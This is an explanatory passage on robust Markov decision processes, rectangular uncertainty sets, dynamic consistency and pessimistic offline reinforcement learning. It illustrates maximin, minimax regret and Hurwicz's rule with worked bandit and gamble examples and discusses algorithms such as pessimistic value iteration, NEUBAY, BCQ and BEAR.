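To see when this gives the maximin value, let π* be the policy that takes the maximizing action in every state. Under any model in U, the reward from one step of π* in state s plus the discounted value of the next state averages at least v(s). Applying this bound to each later state in turn shows that the expected discounted return of π* from s is at least v(s) under every model in U.

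We still need to check that no policy can guarantee more. For each state and action, take the transition probabilities that attain the minimum, and combine them into a single model P*. Under P*, one step with any action is worth at most v(s), so no policy earns more than v(s). If P* belongs to U, every policy therefore has a worst case of at most v(s), and π* is a maximin policy. Otherwise, the equation has used a model that the designers had already ruled out, and its solution is still a valid guarantee but may be lower than necessary.

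### Rectangular sets

Rectangularity is the condition that ensures P* is in the set. A set is sa-rectangular if it has a separate list of possible transition probabilities for each state and action, and every combination of entries is allowed. It is s-rectangular if it has a separate list for each state, with each entry covering all the actions in that state, and every combination of entries is again allowed. An unknown quantity can then affect several actions in the same state, but not two different states. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

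In the toy example, the two actions reach the good state with probabilities p and 1 − p. If p can be anything from 0.2 to 0.9, the uncertainty set is s-rectangular, because p affects transitions only from the start state. It is not sa-rectangular, because the same p determines both actions' transition probabilities.

The smallest sa-rectangular set that contains this one lets p differ between the two actions. Action 1 might then succeed only 20 per cent of the time and action 2 only 10 per cent, so a fair coin toss guarantees only 15 per cent, down from 50, and "always action 1" is the better policy. Wang and Atia (2026), in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, describe this case as one in which nature sees the action before it picks the transition probabilities. Randomizing then gives no advantage, so an sa-rectangular problem always has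 an optimal policy that assigns one fixed action to each state.

For s-rectangular sets, the optimal policy may have to randomize, so the maximum in the robust Bellman equation must be taken over probability distributions on actions. The proof also requires the set to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Grand-Clément shows why with a version of the toy example in which p is either 0 or 1. One trip from the start reveals p, so a policy with memory can toss a coin on the first trip and reach the good state on every later one. With γ at 0.9, this policy guarantees about 4.29, while the best policy without memory guarantees 2.37.

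Including every value of p between 0 and 1 makes the set convex and removes this advantage. If p is one half, both actions are equally good and there is nothing useful to learn, so no policy can earn more than 2.37. Adding models that look milder than the two extremes therefore lowers the guarantee.

### What fails without rectangularity

Robust MDPs with general uncertainty sets lose most of the convenient properties of ordinary MDPs, including the existence of an optimal policy without memory. Grand-Clément gives an example in which a single unknown p is the probability of moving to the first of two states, whatever the current state and action. The uncertainty set is convex but not rectangular. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy without memory guarantees a return of −3.33, while a policy that adjusts after seeing one transition guarantees −2.66.

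The best action in a state may also depend on where the run might have started. In another of these examples, two states share a single p, whose worst value is 1 for the first state and 0 for the second. If the run is certain to start in the second state, the maximin policy takes action 1 there. If the run is equally likely to start in either state, the policy tosses a coin to choose its action in the second state, because no single value of p is worst for both.

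Even computing the worst case of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast solution. The proof uses a network in which only one location gives a reward. The adversary tries to keep the run away from that location for as long as possible, under constraints that limit the average time away. It can reach that limit only with a tour that visits every location once before returning. Computing the worst case would therefore reveal whether such a tour exists, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

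Grand-Clément's notes also prove that rectangularity is the weakest assumption that avoids these difficulties, in the sense that the robust Bellman equation gives the correct maximin value for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor only if the convex hull of the set of transition models is s-rectangular. The equation depends only on which transition probabilities are possible in each state, not on how they are linked across states, so it gives the same value for a set as for the smallest s-rectangular set containing it.

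Two further theorems concern policies that are optimal from every starting distribution. With at least two states and two actions, such a policy exists for every choice of rewards and discount factor if and only if the convex set of transition models is s-rectangular. If the policy must also be deterministic, the condition becomes sa-rectangularity, again after filling in the set.

These theorems require good behaviour for every possible reward function, so a particular problem may still be easy when its set is not rectangular. Unknown rewards are also easier to handle than unknown transitions. For a given policy, the return is a weighted sum of the rewards, so maximin over a finite list of reward functions can be written as a linear program, which computers can solve quickly, without assuming rectangularity.

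### One unknown probability at two steps

Links between states matter even in a two-step problem. A gamble pays p on average at the first step and 1 − p at the second. The value of p is the same at both steps, but the agent knows only that it lies between 0 and 1. The alternative pays a sure total of 0.6, and rewards are not discounted.

The gamble pays p + (1 − p) = 1 on average under every model, so maximin selects it over the sure 0.6. A rectangular set lets p differ between the steps. The worst case is then p = 0 at the first step and p = 1 at the second, which gives the gamble an average payoff of 0, so maximin selects the sure 0.6.

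Alvarez and Ferrando study medical records in which an unrecorded factor may influence both a doctor's choice of treatment and the patient's next state. For each state and treatment, they find all the transition probabilities compatible with the records. These range from a single distribution, when the records determine the probabilities, to every distribution over the possible next states, when nobody in that state received the treatment.

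Combining these lists by backward induction, from the last visit to the first, gives exact bounds if the unrecorded factor is new at each visit, such as a brief flare-up of symptoms. The method is not meant for a persistent factor such as chronic frailty, which acts like the shared p because a patient who is frail at the first visit is still frail at the second.

Rectangularity is also accurate when the transition probabilities may change during a run. Grand-Clément considers an adversary who may choose new probabilities at every step after seeing the current state. Any set then has the same worst case as its rectangular extension, and the best policy needs no memory, since past transitions don't help predict the next one. The extra caution is a mistake only if the designers know that something about the transitions stays fixed and the set leaves this out.

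### Changing one's mind halfway

Now suppose an agent who takes the gamble can swap the second step for a sure 0.3. The table shows the guaranteed total for each plan.

| Plan | Same p at both steps | p may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble at both steps | **1** | 0 |
| Gamble, then take 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Take the sure 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.6** |

With a shared p, the best plan at the start is to gamble and refuse the 0.3. By the second step, however, the first payoff is in the past. An agent that recomputes the worst case of what remains finds that gambling yields 1 − p, which might be 0, so it accepts the 0.3. The plan it ends up following guarantees only 0.3, even though a sure 0.6 was available at the start.

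Seeing the first payoff doesn't prevent this. Suppose the first step gives a payoff of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A payoff of 1 rules out only p = 0, and a payoff of 0 rules out only p = 1. In both cases p could still be arbitrarily close to 1, so the agent still cannot count on any positive amount from the second step.

The agent's choices violate dynamic consistency, which requires that a plan judged best at the start is still judged best when the agent reaches its later steps. Expected-return maximizers who update their probabilities by Bayes' rule satisfy it, because the value of a plan is an average of the values of its continuations. A plan's worst-case value need not be such an average. At the start, the agent considers that a high p is bad for the second payment but good for the first, whereas an agent that looks only at the second step ignores the benefit to the first.

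In *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003), the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider identified the sets for which the problem disappears. They studied choosers who apply Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule at every stage and update each distribution in their set by Bayes' rule. These choosers are dynamically consistent if the set is rectangular with respect to the order in which information arrives. Conversely, preferences that follow the rule at every stage and are dynamically consistent must correspond to a rectangular set. With a rectangular set, the agent in the gamble takes the sure 0.6 at the start, so it never reaches the point where it would change its mind.

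The drawback is extra caution, because the agent gives up a plan that would have earned 1 on average if p really is shared. Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, shows how extreme this caution can be. Suppose the chooser first learns whether the drawn ball is yellow and then its exact colour. The probability of yellow may be anything from 0 to two thirds. If the ball is not yellow, the probability of red may be anything from one third to 1.

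A rectangular set allows every combination of these, so the probability of red ranges from one ninth to 1, even though it is one third for every possible urn. A bet on "black or yellow" could then have no chance of winning, while a bet on "red or yellow" has at least a one-third chance. Maximin therefore prefers "red or yellow", which reverses the common choice in Ellsberg's example. The chooser gains consistency by ignoring the fact that black and yellow balls always total 60, which made "black or yellow" safe.

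Two other remedies keep the shared p. The agent could commit to its first plan, as a program does if its designers compute a policy before deployment and never recompute it. The gamble then does guarantee 1, though finding the best plan for a set of this kind is NP-hard in general. The agent could also foresee that it will accept the 0.3. It would then take the sure 0.6 at the start, which is what the rectangular set recommends anyway. (Agents that change their minds in this way may also refuse free information, a problem for a later section.)

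### When one hopeless model sets the policy

Maximin violates invariance to state bonuses, so a robust policy can change when one model becomes worse by the same amount for every policy. In the toy example, suppose the candidate models are p = 0.2, for a worn machine, and p = 0.9, for a sound one. A worn machine also reduces the reward by 1 at every step under every policy, for a discounted total of 10 when γ is 0.9.

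| Policy | Worn, p = 0.2 | Sound, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | −9.05 | 4.26 |
| Always action 2 | −6.21 | 0.47 |

Without the running cost, the best policy that ignores the past is to choose each action by a fair coin toss, which earns 2.37 under both models. With the cost, every policy earns less on a worn machine than on a sound one, so maximin ranks policies only by their returns on a worn machine (the first column) and selects "always action 2". The choice of action doesn't affect the cost, but including the cost lowers the maximin policy's return on a sound machine from 2.37 to 0.47.

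Memory does not help here, even though the run supplies plenty of evidence. Suppose action 2 has failed on 900 of the first 1,000 trips, as one would expect from a sound machine. Switching to action 1 would then greatly improve the return on a sound machine. But a worn machine could also produce this record, and switching would lower the expected return on a worn machine by a tiny amount. Under maximin, no gain elsewhere can make up for even a tiny loss in the worst column. Designers can prevent this by dropping the worn model once the data make it implausible, but they then need a rule for when to drop it.

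Grand-Clément describes a problem with two models in which no policy can earn more than 1 under the first. One policy earns 1 under the first model and 2 under the second, and another earns 0.5 and 4. Maximin selects the policy that earns 1 and 2, which gains 0.5 under the first model but loses 2 under the second, compared with the other policy. All policies that earn 1 under the first model and from 1 to 2 under the second tie under maximin, and choosing the one with the highest total return across the models avoids a dominated policy.

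### Less cautious uncertainty sets

Shrinking the set is the simplest way to make a robust policy less cautious. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, show what the size of the set does when the adversary may shift the estimated probabilities by a limited amount β for each state and action. The robust Bellman equation is then the ordinary one with a penalty of

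γ × β × (spread of the values)

subtracted from each action, plus a separate penalty if the rewards are also uncertain. If β limits the sum of the absolute changes, the spread is half the gap between the highest and lowest values. For example, a β of 0.2 lets the adversary move 0.1 of the probability from the best next state to the worst. If their values are 10 and 0, this costs 1 before discounting.

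Under this formula, a uniform β doesn't change the policy, because the penalty is then the same for every state and action and lowers all values equally. (This assumes, as the formula does, that the shifts are small enough to leave valid probabilities.) This kind of caution affects behaviour only if some transitions are more uncertain than others. Methods that learn from a fixed dataset, some of which can be recast as robust MDPs, use this by penalizing actions that are rare in the data.

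Another common uncertainty set contains every model in which each step follows the estimated transition probabilities with probability 1 − ε and an arbitrary distribution with probability ε. In the worst case, the arbitrary distribution sends the agent to the worst state, whichever action it takes. Because this outcome is the same for every action, the robust policy is the optimal policy for the estimated model with the discount factor reduced from γ to γ(1 − ε). The only effect of the robustness is to shorten the planning horizon, which may or may not make the agent safer.

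Designers can also exclude transitions they know to be impossible. If an agent moves one square at a time on a grid, a limit on how far models can differ from the nominal model may still allow one in which the agent jumps across the grid. Kumar and colleagues adapt their method to exclude such models.

Replacing an sa-rectangular set with an s-rectangular one gives the adversary a single budget for all the actions in a state. The penalty then also depends on the policy, and it is smaller when the policy spreads probability across actions. If the limit is on Euclidean distance, an even split between two actions reduces the penalty by 29 per cent compared with choosing one of them. The best policy gives positive probability only to actions whose value exceeds a threshold, and under this limit the probabilities are proportional to the excess. Maximin can therefore favour a randomized policy,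 and computing it takes about as long as solving an ordinary MDP.

None of these changes restores a link between states. The "lightning does not strike twice" set does, by limiting the number of states in which the transition probabilities may depart from the estimate. If the estimate in the two-step gamble is p = 0.5 and only one step may depart from it, the gamble guarantees 0.5, compared with 0 under the rectangular set and 1 when both steps share the same p. Grand-Clément includes this set among those that remain manageable under extra assumptions.

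Factor models link states differently, by treating the transition probabilities in every state as known mixtures of a few unknown distributions, so an error in one distribution affects many states at once. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, the problem is easy to solve, but Grand-Clément shows that the result is the same as for the sa-rectangular extension. The distribution that leads to the lowest average value is the worst one wherever it appears, so the link does not constrain the adversary. If rewards also depend on the next state, the link can matter, but computing the worst case of a policy is then NP-hard even with a single unknown distribution. The shared-p gamble is of this kind, because the outcome that gives a reward at the first step is the one that gives none at the second.

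Where the boundary of the uncertainty set lies can matter more than the set's size when designers care about long-run average reward instead of discounted return. Wang and Atia give the example of a state that gives no reward and leads, with probability ε at each step, to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The long-run average is 1 for every positive ε and 0 when ε is 0. If the uncertainty set for ε runs from 0 to 0.1, the worst-case average is therefore 0. Raising the lower end to 0.001 raises the worst-case average to 1, although it would take a lot of data to distinguish a probability of 0.001 from 0.

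## Pessimistic offline learning: maximin over what the data allow

A robust MDP starts from a given uncertainty set. In offline reinforcement learning, the designers have to derive both the uncertainty set and the policy from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or logs of human driving, and the program cannot experiment before deployment. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, justify this restriction by pointing out that a program that learns by experiment makes its worst decisions early, which does no harm in a simulator but can have serious consequences for patients or students.

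### Why the highest estimate misleads

The obvious approach, choosing the option with the highest estimated return, favours options whose rewards in the data happened to be high. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) shows this in a bandit, which is an MDP with a single state and a single step, whose actions are called arms. Suppose ten arms all have a true mean of 0, and the data contain one reward from each, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is about 1.5 on average. Arms with few trials have the largest errors in both directions.

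The problem grows with the number of steps. The Bellman equation takes the maximum over actions in every state and passes the result back to the step before, so one overestimated action late in a run inflates the values of the earlier states and actions that lead to it. An online program would try the action, get a lower reward than predicted and correct the estimate, but an offline program can't try it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which standard algorithms, trained only on a fixed dataset, did worse than the half-trained agent that had collected it.

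### Two arms

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Arm 1 has averaged 0.6 over 1,000 trials, and arm 2 has averaged 0.8 over 10. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a confidence interval for each true mean:

average ± √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ),

where n is the number of trials and δ is the chance of error, here 0.05. The interval for arm 1 runs from 0.557 to 0.643. The one for arm 2 runs from 0.371 to 1, after cutting off the impossible values above 1.

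| | Lowest mean | Highest mean | Midpoint | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | **0.557** | 0.643 | 0.600 | 0.443 |
| Arm 2 | 0.371 | 1 | **0.685** | **0.272** |

A state of nature is a pair of means, one from each interval. Maximin compares the lower ends, which statisticians call lower confidence bounds, and selects arm 1. Minimax regret selects arm 2, because arm 2's mean can be at most 0.272 below arm 1's (0.371 against 0.643), while arm 1's can be as much as 0.443 below arm 2's (0.557 against 1). Laplace's rule weights every value in an interval equally, so it compares the midpoints and also selects arm 2. Hurwicz's rule does the same for any pessimism weight below about 0.66.

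A lottery that picks arm 1 with 38 per cent probability cuts the largest expected regret to 0.169. As in the earlier example of two medical treatments, mixing does not improve the maximin value.

So maximin is the only one of the four rules that clearly favours the familiar arm. That choice is safer if a mean below 0.5 would be a disaster, since only arm 1 rules it out. But if the arms are two treatments for a fatal disease, and every death counts the same, it is much harder to see why it would be safer to give up the treatment that has done better so far.

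### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues extend the lower confidence bound to problems with several steps. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backward from the last step to the first. At each step it does the following:

1. For every state and action, estimate from the data the immediate reward plus the value of the next state.
2. Subtract a penalty Γ(s, a) for uncertainty.
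3. Cut the result to the range that the remaining rewards allow.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, and record that result as the state's value for use at the step before.

The penalty Γ must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, every first-stage estimate is within Γ of the correct value. In a small MDP, the penalty is roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the number of times the action appears in the data for that state. An action with 100 records therefore gets about a tenth of the penalty of an action with one. Online algorithms often add a bonus of the same form so that the program explores actions it has rarely tried, whereas Jin and colleagues subtract it.

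In the bandit, this is exactly maximin over the confidence intervals. With several steps, it is maximin over the set of models whose one-step predictions, computed with the algorithm's recorded values, lie within Γ of the estimates. This condition applies to each step, state and action separately, so the set is sa-rectangular. Each action's worst prediction within the set is its estimate minus Γ, as long as some valid model attains that value. The robust Bellman equation for this set is then the same calculation as the algorithm's, so the algorithm's policy is the maximin policy. The requirement on Γ means that the true model belongs to the set with probability at least 1 − ξ.

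Pessimistic value iteration is more cautious than maximin when the penalty Γ is so large that no model could attain the penalized value. For example, the next state cannot be worth less than the worst state, but the estimate minus Γ may be lower than that. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (Zurek, Zamir and Chen, 2025) uses a version that avoids this by keeping the penalized value of the next state at or above the lowest value of any state.

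Here too, rectangularity makes penalties add up along a run. With a penalty of 0.05 at each of 20 steps, a policy loses a full point, as if all 20 estimates had been too high. Independent errors of that size would usually add up to only about 0.22. Jiang and Xie describe a less cautious alternative that keeps every model that fits the data almost as well as the best-fitting one, then applies maximin to whole policies over that set. The set need not be rectangular, so the policy is much harder to compute.

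Jin and colleagues call their principle pessimism. They also prove that the algorithm is "minimax optimal" for a class of MDPs with a linear structure, meaning that no algorithm can improve much on its guarantee across all the problems in the class. This is a claim about the algorithm's performance, and an algorithm that didn't use maximin could also be minimax optimal.

### Data coverage

The main attraction of pessimism is that it limits the loss even when the data cover some options poorly. Suppose that, in a bandit, every interval contains its arm's true mean. The chosen arm's true mean is then at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the best arm's lower bound. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the best arm's true mean and its lower bound. That gap is at most twice the best arm's penalty, however little the data reveal about the other arms. With several steps,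 the loss is at most twice the total penalty that the optimal policy would incur on average over a run.

The guarantee compares the learned policy with any policy that the data cover well, even if they hardly cover the best one. The learned policy can also outperform the people who produced the data. If doctors usually chose a poor treatment but chose a good one often enough to leave a clear record, the algorithm can pick the good one every time.

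Jiang and Xie measure coverage by comparing how often a policy would take each action in each state with how often that combination appears in the data, and taking the largest ratio. If a policy would spend 10 per cent of its time on an action that makes up 0.1 per cent of the data, the ratio is at least 100. The guarantee weakens with the square root of the ratio, so a ratio of 100 requires 100 times as much data as a ratio of 1 for the same guaranteed accuracy.

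Choosing the policy with the highest plain estimate is reliable only if the data cover every candidate policy well, because a poorly covered one might have the highest estimate by chance. Such coverage is often impossible to get. For example, a problem that branches in two at each of 20 steps has more than a million possible paths, so however the designers collect the data, some path gets less than a millionth of it. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) draws the same contrast for one-step problems, where the usual methods assume that the data cover all policies but methods based on lower bounds don't need that assumption.

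However, Zurek and colleagues prove that when the aim is to maximize long-run average reward, a learner may be unable to find a near-optimal policy from any amount of data that covers only the states a good policy keeps returning to. The learner also needs some records, but only a limited number, from the states the policy passes through on its way to them.

Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, found a different obstacle. In their example, the learner knows that the optimal value function is one of four candidates, and the data cover the best policy well. The better of two opening actions leads, through one of many intermediate states, to a state where the action in the data earns the full reward. The other leads to a state where the full reward requires one of two actions that never appear in the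 data, and the learner doesn't know which. All four candidates give the same value to every intermediate state, so the learner can't use those values to tell which opening action leads where. To find out, it needs enough data to tell apart two nearly equal opening rewards, or to meet the same intermediate state twice. Jiang and Xie's guarantee avoids this problem by assuming that the list of candidates contains the value function of every policy under consideration, not just the optimal one.

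Designers can at least estimate coverage before they rely on any of these guarantees. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends doing so and not deploying the learned policy if coverage is poor.

### Pessimism about policies and about values

"Pessimism" can refer to two procedures, which Liu and colleagues call policy-centred and value-centred, and the two can choose different policies. The policy-centred method finds each policy's lowest return over the plausible models and picks the policy for which this is highest, which is maximin. The value-centred method finds the plausible model, or value function, under which the best policy's return is lowest, and picks that policy. A small table with two plausible models shows how much the results can differ.

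| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Worst | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| G | 0 | 1 | 0 | **0.5** |
| H | 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.4** | 0.6 |

The best available return is 0.5 in model 1 and 1 in model 2. Pessimism about values therefore selects model 1 and follows F, which earns nothing if model 2 is true. Pessimism about policies judges each policy by the model that is worst for that policy, so it selects H, which earns 0.4 in either model. Pessimism about values gives no such guarantee, because it plans for the model with the lowest best return. Pessimistic value iteration does give a guarantee, because it lowers the estimate for each action separately. In the table, it would score F and G at 0 and choose H.

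Minimax regret selects G, so the three procedures choose three different policies. Liu and colleagues base their method on regret. A policy player picks a probability distribution over policies, and a model player picks the plausible model in which that choice falls furthest short of the best policy. The method then discounts the regret for models that are inconsistent with the plausible value functions, measuring the inconsistency along the path of the model's own best policy. This reduces the influence of models that predict a high return from a policy the data barely support. Without the discount, the method would choose G or H with equal probability, giving a largest expected regret of 0.3.

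Jiang and Xie point out that maximizing return and minimizing regret are equivalent in most of reinforcement learning, because when the model is known, regret is a constant minus the return. The two objectives differ when optimizing for the worst case over several models, because the best achievable return varies from model to model. In Jiang and Xie's bandit example, two arms have the same largest regret but different lower bounds, as when one arm's return lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and the other's between 0.2 and 0.7. Each arm may fall 0.3 short of the other, so choosing between them by coin toss halves the largest expected regret, whereas maximizing the worst-case return means always choosing the first arm.

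They also discuss a third objective, the gain over a fixed reference policy, such as the one that produced the data. The learner maximizes the smallest value of

R(π, m) − R(π_ref, m)

over the plausible models m. The reference policy itself scores 0, so the chosen policy is never worse than the reference if the true model is in the set. A hospital may care more about that promise than about any absolute figure.

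Subtracting the reference also fixes maximin's best-known fault, its sensitivity to state bonuses, because a bonus to every policy under one model cancels out. Adding options doesn't change the ranking of the existing ones either, as long as the reference stays the same. By Milnor's theorem, any rule with both properties, other than Laplace's, must violate another of his axioms. This rule violates symmetry, because it treats one policy differently from the rest. In the two-arm example, the learner keeps whichever arm is its reference, since neither arm is certain to improve on the other.

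### Is pessimism better than optimism?

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, put pessimistic, neutral and optimistic methods into one formula. Each arm in a bandit gets the score

average reward + α/√n,

where n is its number of trials, and the method picks the highest score. A negative α gives a lower confidence bound, zero gives the plain average, and a positive α gives an upper confidence bound. In the two-arm example, the pessimistic version picks arm 1 and the other two pick arm 2.

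They then asked how much each method can lose in the worst problem, averaged over the data that problem might produce. For given numbers of trials, the methods do almost equally well: any α in a wide range around zero achieves the lowest possible worst-case regret, up to a logarithmic factor. The arm with the fewest trials limits every method, because it might be slightly better or worse than it looks and no adjustment can reveal which.

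The options here are methods for turning data into a choice, as in Wald's decision theory, and the states are the problems that might have produced the data. Minimax regret over these methods does not favour applying maximin after the data arrive, so a designer who wants to defend pessimism needs another argument.

Comparing the methods on individual problems does not identify a best one either. Pessimism does well when the data contain many trials of at least one good arm, while optimism does well when they contain many trials of all the bad arms, because only the good arms might then still be excellent. Xiao and colleagues prove that any method that is optimal for one problem is arbitrarily far from optimal for another.

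However, datasets that favor optimism are rarer. Suppose five of ten arms, chosen at random, have very many trials and the other five have one each. The pessimistic method then has a smaller upper bound on regret than the optimistic one in at least 251 of the 252 possible selections. A smaller upper bound does not guarantee smaller regret, but each method also did better in some simulations with 100 arms. Pessimism did better when the data came mostly from the best arm or a nearly optimal one, and optimism did better when the data had few trials of the nearly optimal arms.

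Xiao and colleagues do find a criterion that favours pessimism, which measures a method's regret relative to how hard it is to predict the best arm's value. Jin and colleagues' lower bound has a similar form, dividing the loss by the uncertainty along the optimal policy's path, which is why both papers can be right about "minimax optimality". The criterion discounts large losses when the best arm has rarely been tried. That is reasonable if the data come from competent people, who will have tried the good options often. But if the data record bad practice, the criterion discounts the losses that matter most.

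### A Bayesian rival

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) challenge the need for pessimism in practice. They write the standard conservative methods as robust MDPs over the models that agree with the data. They then maximize the average return under a posterior over those models, instead of the lowest return. They call this attitude neutrality toward ambiguity, citing Ellsberg.

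Their introductory example has two arms, and the data contain only arm 0, whose mean reward is 0.5. After deployment, the agent makes 100 choices. A conservative agent with a large enough penalty never tries arm 1. The Bayesian agent tries arm 1 for a while and then stays with whichever arm looks better. It earns slightly less than the conservative agent if arm 1 is worse and much more if arm 1 is better. If the mean of arm 1 is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, knowing that mean in advance would raise the average reward per choice from 0.5 to 0.625, so exploring can gain at most 0.125 per choice on average.

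Maximin cannot justify even one trial of arm 1, because arm 1 might have a mean of 0. For the same reason, the maximin agent in the previous section's worn-machine example ignored a long record of failure. The Bayesian agent needs a policy with memory, because its later choices depend on the results of its early trials.

Without the penalty, overestimated values return. The practical algorithm, which Ni and colleagues call NEUBAY, counters this by simulating long runs. It trains a set of neural networks on the data to predict rewards and next states, picks one of them, and simulates a run in it. The value of an action is the sum of the simulated rewards over h steps plus γ^h times the estimated value of the state where the simulation stops. Most of the overestimation comes from that estimate. With γ at 0.99, the estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.08 after 256.

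Prediction errors accumulate in long simulations, so NEUBAY stops a simulated run when the networks' predictions of what happens next differ too much, compared with how much they differ on the data. It uses this measure of uncertainty to decide when to stop a simulation instead of subtracting it from the reward. The simulations start from all stages of the recorded runs, with the history up to that point, and typically last 64 to 512 steps. Versions with short simulations failed because they badly overestimated values.

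On 33 datasets from two standard collections, D4RL and NeoRL, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading conservative algorithms and set a new best score on 7. It did best on low-quality data and on medium-quality data with moderate coverage. Xiao and colleagues' analysis would suggest this pattern, since a penalty for unfamiliar actions hurts performance most when the familiar ones are poor.

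These results are good evidence that pessimism is not necessary for high average scores, but weaker evidence about safety, because the benchmarks measure average return and a failed experiment lowers the score by only a few points. An agent that explores after deployment takes actions in the real world that nobody in the data tried, and many designers turned to offline learning to avoid this.

The average in Ni and colleagues' method is also closer to Laplace's rule than the word "Bayesian" suggests. It gives each trained network the same weight, so if two training runs end in nearly identical networks, their shared prediction counts twice. One defense is that a prediction should get more weight if many training runs reach it, but then the training procedure in effect sets the prior.

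### The axioms and the confidence level

Since the penalty is a form of maximin, it breaks invariance to state bonuses, just as robust MDPs do. Maximin itself satisfies independence of added options, but it loses this property when the intervals are built in the usual way. Designers who want a 95 per cent probability that all their intervals are right at once have to divide the 5 per cent chance of error among the arms, so each interval widens as arms are added. The intervals in Xiao and colleagues' formula also widen. Suppose arm 2 has averaged 0.8 over 40 trials instead of 10, and the designers then add three arms that have averaged 0.1 over 1,000 trials each.

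| Lower bound | Two arms, 97.5% each | Five arms, 99% each |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.553 | **0.549** |
| Arm 2 | **0.566** | 0.543 |

Adding three hopeless arms changes the choice from arm 2 to arm 1. The wider intervals reduce arm 2's lower bound more because it has fewer trials. A designer who preferred 99 per cent to 97.5 per cent intervals would have caused the same change without adding any arms.

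The confidence level therefore strongly influences the decision, though it looks like a technical setting. Setting it requires a judgement about which states are too improbable to matter, and maximin provides no basis for that judgement. Even the least likely value inside the interval can determine the choice, while a value just outside has no influence, however terrible its consequences. The usual 95 per cent does not depend on what is at stake, so a designer may use the same figure for film recommendations and for drug doses.

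The interval's width also depends on the formula used. Hoeffding's uses only the number of trials and the range of possible rewards. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls such penalties "overly pessimistic" compared with ones that also use the variance. For example, if 1,000 rewards have a standard deviation of 0.05, a standard variance-based interval is about a third as wide as Hoeffding's at the same confidence level.

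For large neural networks, there is often no trustworthy interval. Jiang and Xie report that a common shortcut applies the formula for linear models to the network's last layer, so the guarantee no longer holds. Another popular method penalizes a policy for departing from the one that produced the data, using the logarithm of the ratio between their action probabilities. This penalty constrains the policy only weakly. Making an action ten times as probable adds only 2.3 to the penalty, but doing so at each of ten steps makes the whole sequence of actions ten billion times as probable as it was in the data.

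Finally, all these intervals assume that the data come from the same MDP in which the policy will act. This is the only condition Jin and colleagues place on the data. Suppose doctors gave arm 2 mainly to patients who were already likely to recover, and the records do not show this. Then arm 2's average of 0.8 overstates how well it would work for everyone else, and more such records would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

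## Mixing best and worst cases: Hurwicz's rule in value estimates

Pessimistic offline methods score an action by the lowest value consistent with the data. Two well-known offline algorithms use Hurwicz's formula, which also gives some weight to the highest value.

### The formula in BCQ and BEAR

Both algorithms use Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the value of taking a given action in a given state. For each recorded step, the network trains toward a target equal to the reward plus the discounted value of a good action in the next state. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) wanted to keep overestimated actions out of this target.

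Their remedy is batch-constrained Q-learning, or BCQ. For the next state, it generates ten actions similar to those in the data. Two Q-networks with different random starting points then value each action, and the target is

r + γ × max over the ten actions of [ 0.75 × (lower value) + 0.25 × (higher value) ].

The expression in brackets is Hurwicz's score with a pessimism weight of 0.75. The ten actions are the rows of a decision table, and the two networks are its columns.

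BEAR, which Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, uses the same weighted sum of minimum and maximum, taken over K networks. The paper doesn't give the weight, but Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019) report 0.75 with four networks in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*. None of the three papers cites Hurwicz. Fujimoto and colleagues reached the formula by softening an earlier technique that takes the minimum of two networks, because they wanted to control how heavily training penalizes uncertainty about later steps.

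The match with Hurwicz's rule is exact for a single target but not for a whole policy. Suppose a plan reaches a room with an unknown probability between 0 and 1, and the reward in the room is also unknown, between 0 and 1. The plan as a whole is worth between 0 and 1, so with a weight of 0.75 on the worst case, its Hurwicz score is 0.25. Working backward one step at a time, the room scores 0.25, and applying the rule again to the unknown probability of reaching it lowers the plan's score to 0.0625. Maximin gives 0 either way. When acting, the trained BCQ agent picks the candidate action that its first network rates highest, rather than using the Hurwicz score.

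BCQ was the only algorithm in Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments that matched or beat the data-collecting policy on every task, but those experiments did not isolate the effect of the weight. Wu and colleagues compared the mixture with the minimum of two networks on four simulated robots, with five datasets each. The minimum did slightly better on every robot except Hopper, so they used it from then on. Training with a single network sometimes failed altogether. Having a second network therefore seems to matter more than giving the higher estimate a quarter of the weight.

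### The weight as an exchange rate

In the two-arm example, the best case of arm 2, the one with little data, is 0.357 higher than arm 1's, and its worst case is 0.186 lower. The two arms therefore tie at a weight of

0.357 / (0.357 + 0.186) ≈ 0.66.

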